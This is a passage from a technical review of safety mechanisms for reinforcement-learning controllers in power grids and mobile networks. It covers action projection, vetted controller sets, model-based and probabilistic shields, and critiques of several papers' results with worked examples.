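Projection is most common for continuous actions. The agent draws an action $u$, and an optimiser finds the permitted action $\tilde u$ closest to it:

$$\min_{\tilde u}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde u - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x, \tilde u) \le 0,$$

where $x$ is the state and $s$ contains the safety constraints. For a single generator with an upper limit, this is ordinary clipping. If the limit at 14:00 is 0.7 and the policy is a Gaussian with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 84% of draws exceed the limit and all of them become exactly 0.7.

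If the orders to two generators may total at most 1, a draw of (0.9, 0.5) exceeds the limit by 0.4. Projection replaces it with the nearest permitted pair, (0.7, 0.3), which lowers both orders by 0.2. A draw of (0.8, 0.4) ends at the same point, as does every other forbidden draw on the line through that point perpendicular to the boundary. Because "nearest" refers to numerical distance, projection lowers both orders equally even if one generator is much cheaper to turn down.

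*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this merging of different draws "action aliasing" and shows how it interferes with training. Suppose a deterministic policy orders 0.9, the limit is 0.7 and the best order would be 0.5. A slightly lower order, such as 0.89, is still corrected to 0.7 and earns the same return, so the gradient does not move the policy towards 0.5. A stochastic policy can learn from draws that fall below 0.7, but it may have few of them.

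Projection requires a formula for the constraints, which a learned safety layer can estimate from recorded data if engineers do not have one. In a well-known version that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018, neural networks predict how much an action will change each constrained quantity. Suppose a line is at 95% of its limit and the layer estimates that an order of 1.0 would add 10 percentage points. It then permits orders up to 0.5. This correction is exact for the estimated effect, but if the true effect is 14 points, an order of 0.5 takes the line to 102%.

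### Correcting the policy or the environment

A designer can build projection into training either as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the agent learns as usual from the actions it proposed, and the training algorithm receives no information about the corrections. In the second, the algorithm differentiates through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For a common family of algorithms with stochastic policies, even the individual training updates are identical.

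For deterministic policies, it matters whether projection is part of the policy or the environment. If it is part of the policy, its derivative is always zero perpendicular to the boundary, so the useful part of the gradient disappears. If it is part of the environment, the agent relies on a neural network that estimates returns. A perfect estimate would be just as flat outside the permitted set, but an imperfect one may still slope in a useful direction.

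The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action. With a proposal of 0.9 and a limit of 0.7, the penalty is 0.04 times a weight. If projection is part of the policy, the designer can add this penalty directly to the training loss or train a second neural network to predict the sum of future penalties. Markgraf and colleagues compared these versions on four simulated tasks. The table gives average returns for deterministic policies, and returns closer to zero are better.

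| Task | Environment, no remedy | Policy, no remedy | Environment, best remedy | Policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a quadcopter | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, correcting the environment was clearly better on three of the four tasks. With the best remedy, correcting the policy did as well or better, but training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long. The comparison is somewhat biased towards correcting the policy, because its best result comes from eight combinations of remedy and weight, while the best result for correcting the environment comes from four. For a designer with limited time, correcting the environment is the sensible starting point.

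The penalty also affects how often projection intervenes. On the quadcopter task, the strongest penalty cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. In the building, a penalty eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, because the agent stayed too far from the limits. An operator should track the number of interventions as well as the return, because if projection changes almost every action, the correction rule controls the network more than the policy does.

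*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026) describes a simulated radio network in which forbidden actions are corrected. In each time slot, the agent chooses up to four of 30 devices to transmit. About 34% of device pairs interfere with each other and must not transmit together. Numerical distance between such choices is meaningless, so the correction goes through the proposed devices and keeps a subset that can transmit together without interference.

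The corrected agent served 2,300 to 2,700 packets per 1,000 slots, and the correction intervened in more than 900 of those slots. Four devices form six pairs, so a random choice of four would avoid all conflicts only $0.66^6$, or 8%, of the time. The trained agent therefore seems to have avoided conflicts little better than chance. The uncorrected agent served about 4,000 packets, but this figure must include transmissions that would have failed from interference.

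Ibrahim and Nordin also tried a stricter version, which limits the agent to one device per slot after it proposes too many risky actions. With the settings they chose, this limit applied almost all the time, and throughput fell to about 1,000 packets. Both versions prevented conflicts, but an operator could match the stricter one's result without any learning by letting devices take turns.

### Choosing within a vetted set

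Engineers can also design every action to be safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. At each step, the agent chooses among settings for a conventional controller instead of setting the motors directly. Engineers have checked beforehand that each setting keeps the aircraft within safe limits. The term "forward-invariant" in the title describes a set of states that a system never leaves if it starts inside it.

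Tsai and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning and then compared four ways of choosing from the same settings, with 40 simulated flights each.

| Rule for choosing a setting | Average total reward | Average number of switches | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated value | −1,873 | 27 | 0 |
| 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 | 0 |
| 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 | 0 |
| Entirely random | −2,353 | 987 | 0 |

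Random choice made the total reward 26% worse and switched settings at nearly all of the 1,000 steps, but the largest forward or backward tilt rose only from 18.0 to 18.8 degrees. Within a well-vetted set, randomness reduces performance and increases wear but does not reduce safety, and the operator can know that each choice will be acceptable without predicting it.

Forty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 5.6%, at 90% confidence, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. The proof covers each setting separately, with its own safe region. When the agent changes settings, the aircraft may be inside the old setting's region but outside the new one's, and rapid switching between two individually stable controllers can make a system unstable. Closing this gap would require a single region that is safe under every setting, or a proven minimum time between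 switches. Tsai and colleagues mention a minimum holding time, but the agent switched 987 times in 1,000 steps, so any minimum must have been very short.

A grid company could vet substation layouts in the same way, much as the 2026 grid controller drew on a library of 907 layouts. This would be harder because a layout that is safe at 14:00 may overload a line during the evening peak. So the permitted set would have to change with the state of the grid, and engineers would also have to check the transitions between layouts.

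### When the permitted set is wrong or empty

If the permitted set wrongly includes a dangerous action, masking and projection will not stop it, and training will favour the action if it earns a high reward. Projection is particularly sensitive to small errors in the limit because it puts so many actions exactly on the boundary. In the generator example, if the true limit is 0.69 instead of 0.7, about 86% of the projected orders are too high, compared with only about 3% when the same policy's outputs are rescaled to the permitted range. An engineer who uses projection should therefore set the limit with a margin.

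A set of allowed actions can also be wrong because it excludes the action that would have prevented an accident. In the car-racing game that Yang and colleagues used, a shield that rejected actions caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected where the grass was but not the car's momentum, so the shield's classification of individual actions was unreliable. An agent that could sometimes ignore the shield had 38% fewer violations than the unprotected agent, and reweighting led to 50% fewer. A strict rule based on incomplete information can be worse than no rule, so an operator should test the policy with and without its restrictions.

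The permitted set may also be empty, for example if two lines overload at once and every available remedy would make one of them worse. If the program masks all actions with minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero and returns an error. Many programs instead use a large negative number, such as the −100,000,000 that Huang and Ontañón give as an example. All logits are then equal, so the agent picks uniformly at random among the forbidden actions, without any warning.

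Reweighting divides by zero if every safety probability is zero. If the probabilities are all equally low but above zero, it leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent chooses actions as before even though all of them are probably unsafe. If no action is permitted, the optimiser used for projection returns a "no solution" result. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this case by considering only states with at least one permitted action.

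They also assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted actions is permitted too. Many power stations break this assumption because they must either be off or run at or above a minimum output. If a station's output can be 0 or anything from 0.4 to 1, a proposed output of 0.2 is equally close to 0 and 0.4, so the designer has to decide which to use.

The designer should choose in advance a default action for when the set of permitted actions is empty, and have the program raise an alarm whenever it uses that default. Ascari and colleagues' rules treat stopping as always safe, which is reasonable for a slow vehicle. A power grid has no equivalent, because doing nothing about an overloaded line can start a cascade of failures. By the time the set is empty, an earlier permitted action may already have removed the last safe option, and a check that covers only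 the next step cannot prevent this.

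## Shields computed from a model of the network

A shield uses a model of the network to compute which actions leave a way to stay safe beyond the next step. It blocks the rest, either by masking them or by replacing them after they are sampled.

Much of the work on shields builds on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The shield in that paper depends on the agent's observations and proposed actions, a simplified model of the environment, and a safety specification, which states precisely what must not occur. Because the shield does not depend on the neural network's weights, an operator can keep it after retraining the policy, but would have to redo a proof about the weights.

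### The safety game

The strictest kind of shield treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent's move. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), supply a city and share the load equally. The total transfer is 80, 110, 140 or 170 MW. At each step the agent can hold the transfer or move it one level by changing the output of a power station inside the city. The opponent can then disconnect one of the lines, but only once, and the other line has to carry everything. If that line is overloaded for two steps in a row, protection disconnects it at the second, which blacks out the city. The blackout is the only unsafe state.

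The calculation works backwards from there. If one line is left and carries 140 MW, the agent can only reduce this to 110 MW, which is still an overload, so a blackout is unavoidable. A blackout is also unavoidable at 170 MW. Both states are *dangerous*, meaning that the opponent can force harm whatever the agent does.

With both lines in service and a transfer of 170 MW, the agent can reduce the transfer only to 140 MW. The opponent can then disconnect a line, which leads to one of the dangerous states, so the 170 MW state is also dangerous, even though each line carries only 85 MW. With both lines in service and a transfer of 140 MW, the agent can reduce the transfer to 110 MW, and if a line then trips, there is still time to reduce it to 80 MW. The 140 MW state is therefore not dangerous, and the search stops because it finds no other dangerous states. The shield permits only actions after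 which no move by the opponent leads to a dangerous or unsafe state.

| Lines in service | Transfer | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 80 MW | Hold, raise |
| Two | 110 MW | Hold, lower |
| Two | 140 MW | Lower |
| Two | 170 MW | None |
| One | 80 MW | Hold, raise |
| One | 110 MW | Lower |
| One | 140 or 170 MW | None |

The shield forbids going from 110 to 140 MW with both lines in service, although each line would then carry only 70 MW and a check of the loadings would find no overload. It is still less strict than a rule that no single outage may cause an overload. That rule would allow at most 80 MW, while the shield allows 110 MW because in the model the agent has one step to react.

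In the table, the shield lets the agent raise the transfer from 80 MW to 110 MW when only one line is left, which overloads that line for a step. The shield allows this because the specification forbids blackouts but not overloads. To prevent overloads too, an engineer would have to add them to the list of unsafe states and recompute the shield.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the winning region as the set of states that are neither unsafe nor dangerous. From any of these states, some action keeps the agent inside the region whatever the environment does, so an agent that starts there and takes only permitted actions stays safe for as long as it runs. This holds even if its policy is random, badly trained or unknown to the operator. The time needed to compute the region grows in proportion to the size of the model.

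A shield of this kind also interferes as little as possible. It never blocks a policy that already meets the specification (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*).

Shielding can make training faster as well as safer. In one demonstration in the review article, an agent learned to deliver packages with a simulated drone while a second drone flew nearby. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed, and it never violated the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues also found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their tests. But these results come from small simulated worlds, and according to the review, a shield can also slow learning if it keeps the agent away from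 states it could learn from.

### Limiting the probability of harm

Planning for the worst case quickly becomes too strict. For example, if the opponent could disconnect both lines, no shield would exist. An operator who accepts a small risk can assign probabilities to disconnections instead of assuming that an opponent chooses them.

Let $V_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in every unsafe state, and $V_0$ is 0 in all others. Otherwise

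$$V_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum for an action is its risk, and the shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Bacci and Parker's recursion for checking a trained policy has a similar form but uses the policy's action probabilities. The shield's recursion instead assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step.

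The review article shows the effect of the threshold $\varepsilon$ using a drone that flies between buildings, where the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and riskiest route, through a narrow gap. With $\varepsilon$ at 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little more distance. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, it flew all the way around them. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations in training, and the two shields that allowed some risk gave higher rewards than no shield or the strictest one.

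The assumption of safe behaviour afterwards causes a serious flaw. Suppose a storm has an 8% chance of disconnecting one of the city's two lines at each step, and the transfer is 140 MW. Lowering it carries no risk. Holding it carries an 8% risk of ending up with one line at 140 MW, which counts as unsafe here because a blackout is then certain. The operator's limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits holding, since the agent could lower the transfer at the next step. At the next step the calculation starts afresh and gives the same answer. An agent that holds four times has a total risk of

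$$1 - 0.92^4 = 28\%,$$

and the shield has approved every action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this flaw and accepts it. A shield could instead block an action because of earlier risks, even if they caused no harm, but the paper describes such shields as overly cautious and hard to compute. Heck and colleagues, who are more critical of the flaw, point out that another common design, which compares an action's risk with that of the safest action available, does not limit the total risk either.

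An engineer can limit the overall probability of harm by tightening the shield's threshold. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) calculate this probability for a given policy and shield together, and tighten the threshold in small steps until it is low enough. If the policy is unknown, they use the worst policy that the shield allows. This method can leave much of the permitted risk unused. For an agent that holds whenever the shield allows it, the threshold in the storm would have to fall below 8%. The agent could then never hold the transfer at 140 MW, although doing so once would be within the operator's limit.

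### A risk allowance in the state

The shield needs a record of how much risk the agent has left. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add this number, $q$, to the state. At the start it equals the operator's limit. When the agent acts, it also decides how much allowance $q(s')$ to assign to each state $s'$ that could follow, and the shield enforces two conditions:

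$$\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The first means that the agent cannot, on average, assign more allowance than it has. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, so every state gets at least as much allowance as it needs.

In the storm, the agent starts with $q = 0.10$. If it holds the transfer, there is an 8% chance of the unsafe state, which needs an allowance of 1 because harm has already occurred. This uses up 0.08 and leaves 0.02 for the other 92% of cases, or about 0.022 in each. Holding again would cost 0.08, so the shield no longer permits it outright. It does permit a random choice that holds with a probability of 27% and lowers the transfer otherwise, because 27% of 0.08 is about 0.022. The total risk is then

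$$0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.27 \times 0.08 = 10\%.$$

This shield therefore restricts the agent's probabilities as well as its actions, and a stochastic policy can use the whole allowance where a deterministic one would have to leave some unused. This is possible only if the shield receives the probabilities. If a vendor's software outputs only the action it has drawn, the shield must count the full risk of that action against the allowance.

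Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within the limit during and after training. They also prove that the best policy under the shield comes as close as desired to the best safe policy if $\beta$ is accurate enough. The usual way to calculate $\beta$ starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. They use a method that also produces an upper bound.

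The limit applies to one episode, and the allowance resets at the start of the next. If an episode lasts a day and the limit is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in a year can be as high as 97%.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks with probability limits between 0.1% and 5%. The closest to network control is media streaming, in which an agent refills a buffer of data packets at a fast or a slow rate. It has to keep the buffer from running empty, but the probability of using the fast rate more than 20 times in 40 steps must not exceed 0.1%. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task, and on the four maze-like tasks it earned almost the highest possible reward. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent. Agents trained with two standard methods that limit average cost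 also learned to stay within the limits, but neither method produced good rewards on all the tasks.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that keeps a record, can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the type of example they use, the weather will turn either stormy or hot, with equal probability, a certain risky action leads to failure in both cases, and the permitted probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action only in storms is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the heat. A shield observes only the weather that occurred, so if it leaves both of these policies unchanged, it must also leave unchanged a policy that takes the action in both kinds of weather and therefore always fails.

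Someone has to decide in advance where the risk may be taken. With the risk allowance, the agent decides by giving more of the allowance to storms or to heat. Heck and colleagues propose shields that make this decision instead. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the agent might have done in other circumstances. It is safe, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. Shields that start strict and add permissions one at a time, using logs of what agents have tried to do, worked better in the tests. They stay within the limit and permit much more, though they can need a very large log.

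Two later methods extend the risk allowance. PROSH, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, applies it to average cost and does not need a model. A neural network learns to estimate the lowest future cost of each action, and the shield mixes the policy's probabilities with the action that looks safest until the estimated cost fits the remaining budget. If $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ the largest error in the estimates, the expected cost is at most

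$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a budget of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error $\Delta$ of only 0.1, the bound is 30. An operator would rarely know $\Delta$, since it is the largest error over all states and actions. The bound covers only the average cost.

In practice, PROSH did better than the bound suggests. On four of six simulated robot tasks, its cost stayed below the limit of 10, though on two of these only after a short initial period. On the other two tasks, in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards, the average cost over three training runs stayed below the limit of 5, but the average plus the spread between runs exceeded it. One rival method was always safe on these two tasks but earned almost no reward.

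The other extension, *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026), covers specifications that contain one probability inside another. For example, an operator could require a 90% chance that the agent always remains in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe for good. A person might want to take over in states that fail the inner condition, so the whole specification limits the probability that anyone will ever need to. This may be more useful to people who have to staff a control room than a limit on accidents alone. The method keeps a separate allowance for each probability in the specification and again requires a known model. The tests used four small tasks, including Pac-Man.

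### Learning the model for the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that it requires a model. Two methods from 2026 estimate part of that model from data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) models the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. The method also needs a fallback controller and a set of states within which that controller is known to keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the fallback controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. The agent may act if the whole range of predictions avoids the unsafe states and ends inside that set. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

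Each check has a small permitted chance of error, and these chances add up. In one task, where a robot hops for 1,000 steps, the tolerance was 0.01% per step, so the guaranteed probability of a safe episode was 90%. With the same tolerance, the guaranteed probability for a month of decisions at five-minute intervals would be only about 14%. The guarantee also requires the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates to be accurate, which they were not early in training, when some violations occurred.

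By the end of training, the method had no violations on any of ten tasks, and on seven it had the highest reward among equally safe methods. The hopping robot's perfect record is less impressive than it seems, because the shield intervened at every step and the fallback controller, not the learned policy, controlled the robot throughout. Engineers also have to know a lot about a system to supply such a controller and its safe set. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from an approximation of the simulator's dynamics.

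Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from existing records, without any new trials. They count how often each action led to each result and put a margin around the observed frequency. If the records contain $N$ uses of an action in a given state, the margin is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

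where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the true probability lies outside it. The shield then assumes the most harmful probabilities within the margins. In the experiments, the margins had at least a 90% chance of all being correct at once.

For rare events this takes a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions, each with a $\delta_T$ of 0.0001. If an action was followed by an outage in 2 of 100 records, the margin is 22 percentage points, and the shield has to allow for an outage probability of up to 24%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 50,000 records of the same action in the same state. Grid companies have kept records for a long time, but few of those records show a particular switching action under a particular kind of stress.

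Galesloot and colleagues also assume that engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The list of possible transitions must include even outages that have never happened. Because the shield ignores past risk, it has the accumulation flaw described above.

They tested the shield on four tasks with up to 118,000 states and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield improved the performance of agents trained on the same records when data were scarce, but made little difference when data were plentiful. On Pac-Man, the largest task, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a set of randomly generated tasks, where many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap, shielded agents still sometimes reached unsafe states.

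### Wrong models and late measurements

A shield's guarantee applies only to its model, so any error in the model can make the guarantee false. If the storm disconnects a line with a probability of 12% per step instead of 8%, the agent with the 10% allowance actually runs a risk of about 15%. If protection equipment on the real grid disconnects an overloaded line at once, the strict shield is wrong to permit holding 110 MW, and a single outage blacks out the city. According to the review article, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the vision system recognises the obstacle.

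Engineers can retrain a policy without changing the shield, but they have to update the model and recompute the shield when the network changes. Such changes include building a line or altering a protection setting.

Delay is a less obvious source of error. If measurements in the two-line example arrive one step late, the network may already be down to one line when the agent receives "two lines, 110 MW", and holding the transfer at that level would then cause a blackout. A correct shield therefore has to make the agent lower the transfer. The agent could then never stay at 110 MW for two steps in a row, and the highest level it could sustain would be 80 MW.

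Narasimhan and colleagues build such shields for robots that a remote computer controls over a wireless link. They replace the current state in the model with the last state received and all the actions taken since. In one test, a small car had to follow another and stay at least 0.2 metres behind it while its commands travelled over congested Wi-Fi. The car came too close without the shield but not with it. The average gap was under 1.25 metres when the delay was below 100 milliseconds and about 1.5 metres when the delay rose to around 200. A shield based on measured probabilities of different delays let the car follow more closely than one that always assumed the longest delay.

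### The number of states

Accounting for delay makes the model much larger. In another of Narasimhan and colleagues' tests, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The table gives the model's size and the time needed to calculate the risks.

| Delay | States | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,192 | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 step | 40,960 | 20 seconds |
| 2 steps | 204,800 | 3 minutes |
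| 3 steps | 1,024,000 | 24 minutes |
| Varying, up to 3 steps | 1,277,952 | 66 minutes |

An hour is acceptable for a calculation done before deployment. But here each step of delay multiplies the number of states by five, and this factor grows with the number of actions. For a substation with 55 reconfigurations, the factor would be at least 55.

Models of power grids have far more states, even without delay. The simulated grid in the 2026 challenge has 186 lines, and if each can be in or out of service there are about $10^{56}$ combinations, before counting substation layouts, demand or wind. According to the review article, the best current methods can handle billions of states. Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, the shield can ignore the coins and track only the player and the ghost. This is harder on a power grid, because power from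 one line spreads over all the others. An engineer could consider only single outages, as the N−1 standard does, but the shield would then give up protection against multiple failures. The engineer could instead shield only a small area and assume the worst about the rest, but this may leave few permitted actions.

### States with no safe action

In the two-line example, the shield permits no action at 170 MW. If the model is correct, an agent that starts in the winning region never reaches that transfer, but an operator might switch the agent on when the transfer is already that high, or an event missing from the model might raise it. The strict safety game treats all actions there as equally bad, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

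When no action meets the risk threshold, a shield can use probabilities to compare the actions' risks. In the storm, lowering the transfer from 170 to 140 MW and then to 110 MW carries a total risk of 8%, while holding for one step first carries 15%. Narasimhan and colleagues' shield permits only the action with the lowest risk, while Galesloot and colleagues' shield also permits actions whose risk is within a few percentage points of the lowest. PROSH takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. The review article also mentions a fixed default action, such as landing the drone.

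All of these are sensible, but none restores the original limit. If the operator's limit is 5%, the best available action at 170 MW still exceeds it, with a risk of 8%. The review article's advice when no safe action exists is to lower the safety requirement if possible. The operator of a power grid should make that decision before the agent runs.

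## Safeguards tried in power grids and mobile networks

A shield that plans many steps ahead needs a model of the network, and nobody has a tractable one for a whole power grid. Researchers who build complete control systems therefore mostly rely on simpler checks, such as simulating the next five minutes or switching to a conventional controller at a set threshold.

### Checking grid actions one step ahead

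Malik trained an agent on a simulated grid with 14 substations and placed an automatic check between the agent and the grid. The agent's policy proposes an action, and the simulator calculates what the load on each line would be at the next step. If a line would exceed its limit, the check replaces the action with another. Neither the agent nor a person can override the check.

The table gives averages over 30 episodes without forced outages. Each episode could last up to 200 five-minute steps, or nearly 17 hours.

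| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without the check | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned policy with the check | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random choice with the check | 102.1 | 96% |

The check helped the learned policy, but choosing actions at random with the same check did much worse than the learned policy without it. Survival depended more on which actions the agent proposed than on which ones the check removed. The checked policy fell short of the full episode length by 12.4 steps on average, or 372 steps in total, so at least two of its 30 episodes ended early. If exactly two did, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%, at 90% confidence.

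An action can be safe for one step and still make a later overload unavoidable. Suppose a line is at 90% of its limit, and rising demand will add 4 percentage points at each of the next four steps. A power station can reduce the loading by 2 points per step. If the agent uses it from the first step, the line reaches 98% and never overloads. If the agent does nothing, a check that covers only the next step allows this twice, as the loading rises to 94% and then 98%. At the third step the check blocks doing nothing, but the power station can then only hold the line to 100%, and the line reaches 102% one step later. Shields that check several steps ahead are designed to prevent this.

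The substitute action is another weak point, and Malik describes it inconsistently. In the main text, the check looks for a safe action that changes as few controls as possible. In the appendix, it substitutes doing nothing, which may be unsafe if a line is about to overload. The appendix also limits the agent to doing nothing or disconnecting one line at a time. Such an agent could never reconnect a line, so a series of individually harmless disconnections would leave the grid with fewer and fewer routes.

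Malik ran 20 more episodes with a forced line outage. The unchecked policy survived 50 steps on average, and the checked policy survived 158. The check is supposed to keep every line within its limit, but peak loading in the checked runs averaged 114%. This contradicts Malik's claim that safety is an invariant of the system. An outage can overload the remaining lines before the agent acts, and a check on the agent's actions cannot prevent that.

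A two-level version did best. Its upper level chooses a broad goal for the grid's layout, and its lower level carries out that goal subject to the check. It survived all 200 steps in all 20 outage episodes, with an average peak loading of 85%, and the check intervened only five times. These results seem to be due mainly to the policy, but Malik gives no outage results for the two-level policy without the check, so it is hard to know how much the check contributed.

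On a much larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the original policy with no check, so this result does not show whether the check improves survival. The paper also reads like a draft (it still contains an instruction to insert the figures), and I put little weight on its broader claim that the architecture generalises to unseen grids.

### Reweighting grid actions by predicted overload

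Simulating every option becomes slow when there are tens of thousands of them. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, train a neural network to predict the result instead. Their agent does nothing until some line reaches a hazard threshold. The predictor then estimates, for each available action, the highest line loading at the next step. The system keeps the actions with the lowest predictions, at most 512 on the larger grids, and adjusts their logits:

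$$\tilde z(a) = z(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat\rho(a).$$

Here $z(a)$ is the policy's own logit, $\hat\rho(a)$ is the predicted peak loading as a fraction of the limit, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ set how strongly the prediction counts. Softmax then gives the probabilities, and the agent samples its actions from them during training.

In the running example, the logits are 2.0 for doing nothing, 1.0 for splitting the substation and −3.0 for opening a line. If the predicted peak loadings are 108%, 93% and 120% respectively, and $\beta/\tau$ is 10, the probability of splitting the substation rises from 27% to 62%. The probability of doing nothing falls from 73% to 38%, and that of opening a line falls from 0.49% to 0.08%. If the system kept only the best two actions, the probability of opening a line would be zero.

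This method makes good actions more likely but does not rule out bad ones. It combines masking with reweighting, but the mask keeps the highest-ranked candidates even if the predictor forecasts that all of them will overload a line. The mask also leaves no margin for prediction errors, and the system does not check the action again after sampling it.

Dogoulis and Cordy tested it on three simulated grids, with only five unseen one-week episodes on each. A full week is 2,017 steps. The last column gives the decision time of the strongest competing method, which was an exhaustive one-step simulation on the first two grids and a specialised competition agent on the third.

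| Grid | Steps survived, policy alone | Steps survived, with predictions | Decision time | Rival's decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 | 2,017 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 1,391 | 1,774 | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 buses, with attacks on lines | 113 | 435 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the largest grid, the predictions nearly quadrupled survival time, but only to 435 steps, or about 36 hours. The competition agent, restricted to the same kind of action, lasted about 60 hours. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the difference to their limit of one action per step, whereas the benchmark allows several. The speed advantage matters little here because both agents decide in under a tenth of a second and decisions are five minutes apart.

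### Written specifications for antenna tilt

The problems in mobile networks are less severe. Tilting a base station's antenna downwards strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves people at the edge without coverage. Ericsson researchers Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) added a safeguard to learned tilt control in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*. It continuously compared the agent's performance with that of safe baseline policies to decide which changes to allow.

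A year later another Ericsson group let the network engineer write the safety requirement. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which an agent for each cell can tilt the antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone. The requirement is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating that something always or eventually happens in a sequence of events. The system builds a model from the agent's simulated experience, keeping only the measurements used in the requirement and sorting their values into a few ranges. It then searches the model for sequences that break the requirement and blocks any action with a 10% probability of leading to one.

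With one requirement, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%, which still left more than 18% unsafe. The total reward rose by 68.5%. This gain is not very surprising, because the reward already included coverage and signal quality, two of the things the requirement protected. Nikou and colleagues also report that the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The threshold permits some risk, and the simplified model may lose information that matters for safety, a problem the group left for later study.

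The published requirements also show how easily a formula can differ from what it is meant to say. Nikou and colleagues explain one as "SINR, coverage and quality are never degraded together", where SINR measures signal strength relative to interference and noise. But the formula is much stricter, requiring all three to be good at all times. They say another requires that the antenna never overshoot its area, but the formula requires only that overshooting stop at some point. A shield would enforce the formula rather than the explanation, so an engineer should test a specification on example sequences before relying on it.

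If a requirement is impossible to meet, the engineer must relax it, according to *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021), a short paper on the same tool. The tool's screen shows permitted actions in blue and blocked ones in red, and has a switch that turns the shield off. The engineer therefore has final authority, though the work was done in a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users.

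### Predicted delays in network slicing

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) applies a similar idea to a faster task. Every tenth of a second, an agent divides a base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. A separate model, built from decision trees, predicts the average delay that the proposed division would cause. If the prediction exceeds the operator's limit, a safety layer switches to the numerically closest division whose predicted delay is within the limit. The operator can change the limit without retraining the agent.

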